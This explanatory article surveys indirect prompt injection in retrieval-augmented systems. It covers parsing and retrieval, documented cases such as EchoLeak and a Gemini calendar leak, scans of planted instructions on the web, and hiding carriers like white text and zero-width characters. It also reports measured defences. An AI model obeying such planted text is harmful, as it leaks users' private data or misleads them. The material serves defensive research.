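# Indirect prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation: how planted instructions reach the model, and how to test for it realistically

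## Retrieval-augmented generation and the injection problem

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. A model's training data stops at some date and leaves out private material. Retrieval lets the model answer from newer or private documents, such as this morning's email or a company's internal manuals, and cite the passage it used.

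In an indirect prompt injection attack on a retrieval-augmented generation system, someone who is neither the user nor the developer places instructions in a document. The system retrieves the document, and the model follows the instructions as if they came from a person entitled to give them. The attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt" (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

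### From file to answer

A company that sells coffee machines might give its support staff a help assistant. The assistant searches a corpus (the collection of documents it can access) of customer tickets, email in a shared support inbox, and web pages from the company, its suppliers and user forums. A staff member asks the assistant how long a customer has to return a machine.

A retrieval-augmented generation system does most of its processing before a user submits a query. It first parses each file into plain text. The parser strips the markup from web pages, extracts the words from PDF attachments and may run text recognition on images. Its output can differ from what a person sees on the screen, since it may drop visible text and keep invisible text.

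Next the system cuts the text into chunks of a set length, which it will index and retrieve separately. A long ticket may become six chunks. The system does this partly because embedding models, which handle the next step, accept limited input. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that takes at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). A short passage also matches a specific question better than a whole manual does.

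An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the retriever scores every chunk against it. The usual score is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

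which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The retriever returns the k chunks with the highest scores, the top-k; Chang and colleagues use k = 5 in their experiments. This score carries no information about who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. A paragraph from a customer's ticket competes with the official returns policy on equal terms, and wins if its embedding lies closer to the question.

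Many systems add a reranker, a slower but more accurate model that reorders the retrieved passages and keeps the best few. The application puts these passages into a template with the developer's instructions and the question, then sends the result to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. In some systems, the generator can also take actions by writing a request in a fixed format, which ordinary software carries out. The help assistant, for example, might be able to send an email or issue a refund.

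Outsiders can enter this pipeline at its first step by writing something that the system will later index, and most research on attacks has focused on this step. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 study attacks that begin in the corpus, before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers propose defences with their main control there.

### One stream of tokens

The generator receives the developer's rules, the employee's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers use special markers, called role tags, to divide this sequence into system instructions, user messages, the model's own earlier output, and material returned by a tool such as a search. Each role is supposed to carry a certain authority.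 The model should use text from a tool to inform its answer, but should not follow instructions in that text.

The tags, however, are also tokens in the sequence, and the model learns their authority through training. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the order of authority that OpenAI trains its models to follow: system above developer, developer above user, user above tool. OpenAI built a set of simple training conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one and a short program can check which the model followed. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained on these conversations resisted injected instructions better than the original on two test sets, one academic and one internal. The order is still a learned preference, however, and the software does not enforce it. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of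 a text largely from how it sounds, and that this impression can override the tag. In its public explanation of prompt injections, OpenAI calls robustness against them a "hard, open problem".

The failure can occur without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client in which the model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, was told to summarise incoming messages and never act on requests inside them. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its reader to send back a confirmation. The request was harmless and plainly meant for the human recipient, but the model sent the confirmation email.

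Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the missing boundary. Treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, and compare what the model does when x sits with the data against what it does when x sits with the instructions:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

Here D measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many triples of s, d and x. A model that just joins its two inputs scores zero, because the joined text is the same in both cases. To estimate separation, the group built 9,160 test items. In one of them, the task is to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the extra request asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output when the request is in the data, the model has answered a question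 that it should only have treated as part of the text to classify. None of the models they tested separated the two inputs well. Those models are at least two generations old, but the measure applies to any later model.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and knowledge poisoning

Three attacks on the help assistant look alike from a distance, and they need different defences.

- Direct injection: a user of the assistant types a message meant to make it drop its developer's rules and show confidential tickets.
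- Indirect injection: a customer files a ticket containing an instruction to the assistant to give staff a false support number, and the assistant retrieves it for someone else.
- Knowledge poisoning: a forum member posts a page stating that the return period is 90 days when it is 30, and the assistant repeats the figure.

Knowledge poisoning would work even on a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The forum page contains a false statement rather than a command, and a retrieval system is meant to pass on what its documents state. Stopping the model from obeying retrieved text would therefore not prevent the 90-day answer, while fact-checking may miss an instruction that makes no factual claim. Definitions of knowledge poisoning vary in the literature. Xu and colleagues include any malicious content that enters the corpus before retrieval, even planted instructions, but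 a narrower definition that covers only false statements keeps the two mechanisms separate.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the person attacking a language model was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", so an attacker could reach other people's systems by leaving text where those systems would find it. They listed several routes: public web pages that a search might return, emails sent to an automated assistant, documentation inside shared code, and text that users copy and paste without reading closely.

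Their demonstrations covered what happens after the injected text reaches the model. The team built a mock chat application on OpenAI models and gave it tools for search, email, an address book and memory, all of which returned content prepared in advance. They also tested a live product, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They put the instructions in a page on their own machine to keep the attacks off the public web. The injected text steered the model in both settings, and often kept doing so for the rest of the conversation. But no planted page had to compete with other pages for a place in the search results, and the paper reported no success rates. In tests on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, injections became much less effective once the team embedded them in larger programs, which suggests that their effect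 depends heavily on the surrounding text.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers recognise the pattern from databases. Programs send commands to a database in SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it, so text that should have been data becomes an instruction. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Processors offer similar protection because they can mark regions of memory as not executable. Zverev and colleagues cite both as the kind of separation language models lack.

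The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is harmful. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C published on the NCSC's site in December 2025, accepts that the two look similar but argues that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database treats commands and stored values as different kinds of thing, so software can keep them apart. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and there is no equivalent of the empty slot that a SQL query can reserve for data. An engineer who treats prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will look for a single fix, and may believe a vendor who claims to sell one.

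David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software around the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For the help assistant, the rule is sound but restrictive. Customers may not issue refunds, so the assistant may not issue them either when it has just read a customer's ticket, and most questions about returns will retrieve one.

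It remains open whether a boundary between instructions and data is impossible or merely absent so far. David C leans towards impossible. He writes in one place that complete mitigation may never come, and argues in another that the risk "can't be mitigated" and that developers should aim to reduce it. The paper *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction into the model's architecture. Each token receives one of two internal representations, depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data, so the distinction is present from the first layer and does not depend on a tag in the text. This gives the network a cleaner signal, but the network must still learn to act on it, whereas a database does not have to learn to handle a parameterised query.

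### What the attacker can do and see

The basic threat model (what an attacker can do and knows) for indirect injection assumes only that the attacker can write one document that the system will index. The attacker cannot see the model, the prompt or the rest of the corpus. Any customer of the coffee-machine company who can open a ticket meets this description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the attacker needs only to put content somewhere in the system's surroundings, and does not need access to the channel between the user and the assistant.

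Studies often assume an attacker with a little more access. The attacker in Chang and colleagues' work also plants a single item and sees neither the corpus nor the inner workings of the retriever and the model, but can send texts to the embedding model and read the embeddings it returns. This assumption is reasonable if a company uses a commercial embedding service that anyone can rent, but less so if it runs a private one. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can run unlimited automated probes against the chatbot itself, which is reasonable for a public chatbot. However, an outsider who files a ticket with the coffee-machine company has no access to the staff assistant and may never learn whether the attempt worked.

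The assumption that the attacker knows the question is easier to overlook. Chang and colleagues build each planted text for a given target query, so their attacker knows what the user will ask but nothing about the competing documents. A real attacker can guess that somebody will ask about returns, but not how they will word the question. Xu and colleagues use this distinction as one axis of their classification. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 study attacks that target an aggregate effect across unknown future questions or records the attacker has yet to discover. Only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers centre on that setting.

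Despite these limits, a planted document has one large advantage over a direct injection, which affects only the attacker's own session. The document stays in the corpus and, as Ahmed and colleagues observe, can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

### Attack success rate

Researchers report the outcome of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached:

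attack success rate = successful trials / all trials.

An attack success rate is simple to calculate, but its meaning depends on what is being measured. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, which attacks and goals the trials represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model past its own safety rules, but the argument also applies to injection. They liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, which would be invalid at any sample size.

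A person, another model or a simple text search judges whether an attack succeeded, and any of these can make mistakes. If the planted ticket promotes a false support number, a text search for that number will wrongly count an answer as a success if it quotes the number to warn the reader. The reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. With the same model and the same attacks, a study that tries each attack ten times and counts it as successful if any attempt works will report a higher rate than a study that tries each attack once.

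In retrieval systems, the attack success rate depends heavily on which questions are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planted ticket reaches the model's input for 5 of every 100 questions about returns, and that the model follows the instruction in 60% of those cases. A frozen-context test, which pastes the ticket straight into the input, gives a success rate of 60%. A test that puts the ticket into the corpus and asks all 100 questions gives 3%. If a tenth of staff questions are about returns, and the ticket is never retrieved for anything else, the rate over all questions is 0.3%.

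The smallest of these figures may understate the danger. If staff ask 100 questions about returns in a month, and each carries an independent 3% chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The true figure could be well below that, because staff repeat themselves and the same wording retrieves the same chunks, so the chances may not be independent.

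## Who plants instructions, and where they have been found

An attacker needs only to write one document that a system will index, so anyone whose writing the system takes in could be an attacker. The coffee-machine company's help assistant reads web pages, forum posts, emails and tickets, and a different group of outsiders can write each of these.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What the writer can gain |
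|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Anyone with a website | Praise or links in AI answers, fewer scrapers, sometimes payments or passwords |
| Comments, reviews and listings | Any user of someone else's site | The same, under the name of a site that readers already trust |
| Inbound email and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the address | A misleading summary that helps a scam, or the recipient's private data |
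| Shared files and tickets | Customers, suppliers, contractors, staff | Other customers' records, refunds, wrong advice to staff |
| CVs, court filings, papers under review | Applicants, litigants, researchers | A favourable decision |

The evidence is uneven across these rows. Anyone can scan the public web, but only mail providers and the security companies that filter mail can search many inboxes, and outsiders usually can't see a company's tickets and shared drives. Most published findings therefore concern web pages, which may be a small part of what a company's own system searches.

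### The open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted injected instructions in a web sample of known size, which the industry reports of the same year do not do. They used about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases built from known attack patterns, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. They then checked the 27,860 matches and removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss such attacks. This left 12,075 injected instructions across 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

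Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions themselves, and over half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and a browser does not display. A retrieval system may discard headers before indexing, so 8 in a million is not the rate at which injected text reaches a model.

The instructions are also repetitive. The group assembled a larger set of 15,387 by adding cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and 54 templates account for 95% of it. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the set, which suggests one operator or one shared configuration file rather than many separate decisions. About two thirds of the Common Crawl pages that also had an archived copy from a year earlier already carried an injected instruction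 then.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold 2–3 billion pages each. Google first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, then used its language model, Gemini, to check whether each suspicious text looked out of place on its page. People reviewed what remained. Early attempts mostly turned up research papers and security articles that quoted the phrases. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem and confirmed only 43% of their Common Crawl matches.

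Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and saw a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it had corrected for snapshot size, which matters because a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion. A rise is plausible, but the figure is too uncertain to use for a forecast.

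In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". The article does not say how many pages Forcepoint searched, so the ten examples cannot show how common such sites are. Sewani thinks that shared wording across sites points to organised tooling. However, people copying a phrase from a blog post would produce the same overlap, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

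Page counts can also overstate how widely an instruction is deployed. Sewani calls instructions that send the user to the author's own site one of the most widely deployed types, but Khodayari and colleagues found a template of this kind 1,262 times, all on a single host.

### Comments, reviews and listings

Visitors to a site plant far fewer instructions than its owners, at least on the pages researchers can examine. In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 220 instructions to comments, forum posts and similar contributions. These appeared on 127 pages across 81 hosts, or about one page in 9 million. Another 2,124 instructions came from people who supply a platform's main content, such as job advertisements, and appeared on 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts. Both counts are probably too low, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login,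 where the public now posts much of its writing.

Someone who posts a comment on another site can borrow that site's reputation. Once a parser has turned the page into plain text, the article and its comments may look like the work of one writer. Microsoft (2026) also warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may treat its comments the same way, but reports no test of this.

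### Email and calendar invitations

Attackers can email planted instructions directly to a chosen person, so the instructions don't have to be found on the web. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that used this method. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a sender by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and hidden text meant to make the recipient's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The summary might then draw attention to an email the recipient had overlooked.

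Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. It did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arete's *Google Gemini Flaw Hijacks Email Summaries for Phishing* describes a similar, earlier flaw in Gemini for Workspace. Gemini followed hidden instructions in an email it was summarising, and the summary directed the user to a phishing site. When an assistant is summarising a particular message, text planted in that message does not have to compete with other documents for a place in the model's input.

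EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is closer to the basic retrieval attack. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own mail and documents. Smith (2026) reports in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that a single email could make Copilot leak sensitive data without the recipient opening it or clicking anything. Researchers exposed the flaw, which has since been fixed.

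For the attack to work, Copilot had to retrieve the planted email on its own, the model had to treat some of the email's text as an instruction, and the data had to leave by a route that needed no click. In the first step, Copilot had to select the email from a corpus that included the recipient's other messages and files. A demonstration proves that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary questions would lead Copilot to select the email.

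The security company Miggo disclosed the Gemini calendar case in January 2026. The Hacker News, quoting Miggo's report, describes the sequence:

1. The attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with an instruction, in ordinary language, in its description.
2. The event sits in the target's calendar and does nothing.
3. The target asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday.
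4. Gemini reads the target's events, including the planted one, and follows the instruction.
5. It summarises the target's private meetings for a particular day, creates a new event and writes the summary into that event's description.
6. It gives the target a harmless answer. In many company set-ups the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

The flaw has since been fixed. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as a bypass of Calendar's privacy controls. This fits David C's description of a confused deputy, because Gemini could read meetings that the attacker could not.

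Gemini retrieved calendar events in this case, but there is no sign that it ranked them by similarity. Dataconomy (2026) reports that a question about the schedule made the assistant load all relevant events. An attacker who picks a date when the target is likely to be busy can therefore expect the assistant to load the planted event, even if its text doesn't resemble the question or rank in the top-k. The calendar attack shows what a model with access to tools may do after it reads an injected instruction, but it is weaker evidence about systems that choose five chunks out of a million.

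### Shared files and tickets

This category includes the coffee-machine company's ticket queue, shared drives, wikis and the other collections that enterprise search products index. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues searched public web servers, and Microsoft and Barracuda examined email, so their figures don't cover these collections. EchoLeak is the closest disclosed case because Copilot searches a company's internal material, but the attacker's text arrived by email.

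Attackers could gain more here than on the web because, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, customer-support systems often sit close to user data, internal software and transactions. In their data, such systems were the main targets of instructions to reveal secrets or run commands, although those instructions were on web pages. Barracuda gave an example aimed directly at a support bot, a fake maintenance request meant to make it reveal its configuration.

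Smith points out that most documents in legal disclosure, the exchange of documents before a trial, were written before anyone expected a dispute, by people who had no reason to address a reviewer's software. The risk is in what people wrote afterwards. The same reasoning applies to most company archives. An injected instruction is unlikely to be in a ten-year-old product manual and more likely to be in a ticket that an unknown customer opened this morning. Averaging the risk over the whole corpus would hide that difference.

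### CVs, court filings and papers

Job applicants have an obvious motive to plant instructions for the software that screens them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists hidden "hire me" prompts in CVs among the earlier real cases. Barracuda described one that told the screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promote a job candidate, on 40 pages across 23 hosts. A web scan can find only CVs published online, and most CVs go straight to an employer.

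Employers also plant instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found application forms with instructions for any AI system filling them in to reveal itself.

Researchers have also hidden prompts in academic papers to influence peer review. Unit 42 cites press reports from July 2025 of such prompts, which were meant to get a positive review from any referee who gave the paper to a language model. The motive is similar to the job applicant's, and the target is an individual referee, who may not be allowed to use a model.

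Smith describes two cases from the courts. In one, from Brazil, lawyers put a command in a petition telling an AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of its other instructions. The court's system flagged and blocked the command. Smith takes the court's AI to be the target, but the wording would suit an opposing lawyer's software at least as well, since it is the opposing side that contests a petition.

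In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case, a claimant without a lawyer used white text on a white background in his filings to tell any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as an error to be corrected in his favour. After the text was discovered, he lost his right to file electronically. The court said that it did not use AI to review filings. Smith thinks the opposing solicitor is the person most likely to run such a document through AI software, and a solicitor has less reason than a court to disclose that the software followed hidden instructions.

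In most of these cases, someone deliberately gives the model the document, often in full, so no retriever has to select it. A frozen-context test therefore simulates a CV screener or an AI-assisted referee fairly well, but it poorly simulates a system that searches ten thousand CVs for the best match to a job description.

### What the writers want

Unit 42 ranks injected instructions by the harm they would do if a model obeyed them. Nonsense output and protection against scrapers rank as low, biased hiring decisions and reviews as medium, fraud as high, and data destruction as critical. The ranking does not depend on whether the author was serious or whether the instruction could work. For example, Google found pages with commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine. These would count as critical in Unit 42's scheme, but Google thought them unlikely to succeed and mostly saw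 individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

Khodayari and colleagues grouped their 15,387 instructions by meaning and labelled each group by hand. One instruction can have several labels, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
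| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The table has no separate row for pranks, although Google found many of them, including invisible text that changes an assistant's conversational tone. One of Sewani's ten sites contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another contains an instruction to work the word "cows" into the summary. Much of what Khodayari and colleagues label as disruption may also be pranks. A request for random numbers could be a joke, sabotage or a site owner's revenge on scrapers, and the wording alone seldom shows which. Some instructions are meant to help. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to obey the commands it discusses.

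Some planted instructions are more clearly sabotage. Google found a page that lures AI visitors to a second page, which sends them endless text. Sewani describes a visible command to delete a directory whose name suggests it holds backups.

Ordinary businesses plant most promotional instructions. Microsoft spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. The prompts were in links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers.

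Microsoft's figure, which often appears beside the web scans, counts prompts that no system retrieves. They arrive in the place reserved for the user's message when someone clicks a link, so a model trained to rank users above retrieved documents would give them more authority. Microsoft did not say how many links it had reviewed, and it found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The 50 prompts do show that respectable companies will plant instructions for a commercial advantage when the tools are free. Those companies also publish web pages, and Google found promotional instructions on web pages too, one of them apparently generated by an automated marketing tool.

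Attempted theft and fraud are rare in these collections, and some of the examples may not be real attempts. One site in Sewani's collection contains instructions for AI assistants to send the author a secret API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The same text includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in security-training puzzles, so the page may be an exercise. Another site has full instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Sewani thinks the detail suggests that the author wanted the payment made, but a prankster could have written equally detailed instructions.

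The scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 is more convincing, because its author was plainly trying to take people's money. The page sold "military glasses" with fake comments and a fake discount, and the author had hidden text in it to tell any AI system checking the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad checker.

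Google saw few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. EchoLeak and the calendar attack, the most capable data-theft attacks described here, were both demonstrations by researchers.

### Known phrases and unknown successes

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions in their data try to replace the model's task outright. Their method made such a result very likely, because they searched for phrases from known attacks, and many of those phrases tell a model to drop its task. This search would miss an instruction written as an ordinary request. For example, the team-event email Zverev and colleagues used contained nothing the search would find, yet the model acted on it.

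The same limit applies to Google's finding that real attempts are unsophisticated. Careful attackers avoid well-known phrases, and Google acknowledges that its scan could miss uncommon ones. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. It may omit instructions in other languages, disguised text and instructions in images, and it cannot include pages that show the injected text only to AI visitors.

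Finding a planted instruction also does not mean that any model has obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct instructions from their collection, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. With the page reduced to plain text, the format closest to what most retrieval systems index, the rate was 3.9% overall and 8% for the smallest models. Closed-source models complied in 5 of 800 runs. The sample consists largely of crude, fixed texts written with no particular system in mind, so these rates describe the planted instructions now on the web and are little guide to how often an attacker who has studied one target would succeed.

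Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports no more than a handful of confirmed victims as of May. That count can miss victims, because a successful theft may leave them with nothing to report. In the calendar case, the person whose meetings leaked would have seen a harmless answer and a new calendar event.

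## What survives parsing and chunking

A planted instruction can affect a retrieval system only if it survives parsing and chunking and gets into the index. Neither step is a security measure, although chunking may break up a planted document by accident.

### From file to plain text

A web page arrives as HTML, which is text wrapped in tags, along with style rules for displaying it. A browser applies the style rules, which may hide some of the text, but a simple parser ignores them and keeps all the text between the tags. Emails have the same problem. Many also contain both a formatted and a plain version of the message, which don't have to match, so the parser may index the version that the recipient never sees.

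About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers don't display and many parsers drop, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers. The 4,608 instructions inside ordinary page elements are more likely to reach an index. When the group reloaded those pages in January 2026, about a third of these instructions were gone. Of the 2,939 it could still check, 92% were hidden.

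The most common hiding method was low contrast between text and background, with 2,397 cases. This count includes any contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum in web accessibility guidelines for normal text, so some of these cases may be pale but readable. Only 281 instructions used style rules that switch an element off, so a parser that checks only for those rules would miss most of the hidden text.

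PDFs are harder to parse because the format separates a page's appearance from its text. The file stores a series of character codes. The font turns each code into a shape on the page, and a separate table turns it into a letter for searching and copying. The PDF standard does not require the shapes and the letters to agree, as Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. They define two properties that a safe parser would have. If V(D) is the set of claims a person can see in document D, and X(D) is the set of claims in the extracted text, then

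- soundness means that X(D) contains no important claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it;
- completeness means that X(D) leaves out nothing in V(D) that would change the result of the task.

Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the two views differ and tested them on 16 PDF processing tools. Every tool failed on some of them, from 9 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for Pdfium. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two open-source libraries, kept every piece of hidden text. Some mismatches need no hidden text. On a two-column page, for example, the parser may read the columns in the wrong order and attach a return period to the wrong product.

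The same study sent PDFs to seven commercial AI services, and each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. The count includes any mismatch that worked at least once in ten attempts, although most of those worked in eight or more. The planted text was false claims, not instructions, so the study shows what reaches a model but not whether the model would obey planted instructions.

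Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested Word files and web pages as well as PDFs. They tried 19 hiding techniques on five popular data loaders, the programs that read files into a retrieval system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios.

One remedy is to turn each page into an image and read the text from that, so the system works from what a person would see. This removes most of the mismatch between extracted and visible text, but a service may not do it consistently. Liu and Ming found one web product that seemed to use page images for short PDFs but switch to extracted text for longer ones, which let hidden text back in.

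### The carriers

A carrier is the place in a file that holds the injected instruction. The main carriers also have ordinary uses, so a system that deletes them all will lose some real content.

| Carrier | What a person sees | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | Nothing, because style rules hide the text | Notes and menus that open on a click |
| Off-screen styling | Nothing, because the text lies outside the visible page | Text meant only for screen readers |
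| Image descriptions (alt text) | The image, unless it fails to load | Describing images to blind readers |
| Accessibility labels (ARIA) | A button or form field without the label | Telling screen readers what a control does |
| Zero-width characters | Nothing, or normal-looking words | Joining or separating letters in some scripts |
| PDF text layers | The page, often a scanned image | Searching and copying text from scans |

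The last row shows why a blanket rule against invisible text would fail. When someone scans a paper contract and runs text recognition on it, the software lays the recognised words invisibly over the image, as the company OneOffTech points out. A parser that discards all invisible PDF text would return nothing from that contract.

Zero-width characters take up no space on screen. An attacker can use them to break up a word so that a filter no longer recognises it, or to carry invisible text. Parsers treat them differently. In the comparison of PDF parsers in OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, some turned these characters into ordinary spaces, which split words apart. It is hard to predict whether the model will still read the instruction in the damaged text.

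A system has to look for hidden text before it finishes parsing. A PDF records the position, colour and size of each piece of text, and whether to draw it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that a filter working on plain text no longer has this evidence. An injected instruction may have unremarkable wording and be suspicious only because it is printed in white on a white background.

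Parsing may also remove evidence that a sentence is suspect. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, the compliance rate was 3.9% on plain text and between 0.2% and 1.1% on formats that kept more of the page's structure. Markup can show that a sentence came from a hidden element, which is some reason to distrust it. Most retrieval systems discard markup because it takes up space in the chunk and has little to do with the question.

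### Success by carrier

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, compared carriers in a complete retrieval system. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, has 6,200 pages styled like social media posts, with 980 to 1,330 for each of five web carriers. Each page with an injected instruction has a matching control page. About half of the pages are visible variants and half are hidden. The benchmark also includes harmless pages that contain commands, and about 200 PDF and SVG (vector image) files.

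Guo and Wei indexed the pages with BM25, a keyword retriever, and with several embedding models. By default, they gave the generator the top five chunks. The generators were Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all older and mostly small models. They used an automatic judge, which they checked against human raters, to determine whether each answer followed the injected instruction.

They tried three defences:

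- **Sanitising** removes hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes from the page before indexing, but keeps visible text.
- **Unicode normalisation** replaces unusual forms of characters with standard ones and strips out zero-width characters.
- **Citation gating** requires every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage, and makes the model rewrite any sentence that does not.

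The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "All defences" combines the three.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen styling | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
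| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Guo and Wei report using one prompt throughout, which told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, so "no defence" is not quite accurate. The models still followed about a quarter of those instructions.

The 95% confidence intervals for the first three carriers overlap heavily (27% to 41% for hidden spans, 21% to 34% for image descriptions), so their order means little. The rate for accessibility labels is clearly lower. The 24.9% average gives each carrier equal weight and would change with a different choice of carriers. It also doesn't estimate risk on the open web, where injected instructions are far rarer than in this corpus.

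### Why each defence misses some carriers

Sanitising works on the structure of a page, so it cuts the success rate of hidden spans from 34.0% to 12.3% but does almost nothing about zero-width characters, which sit inside ordinary text. Normalisation works on characters, so it is effective against zero-width characters but does little about hidden spans, which usually consist of standard letters.

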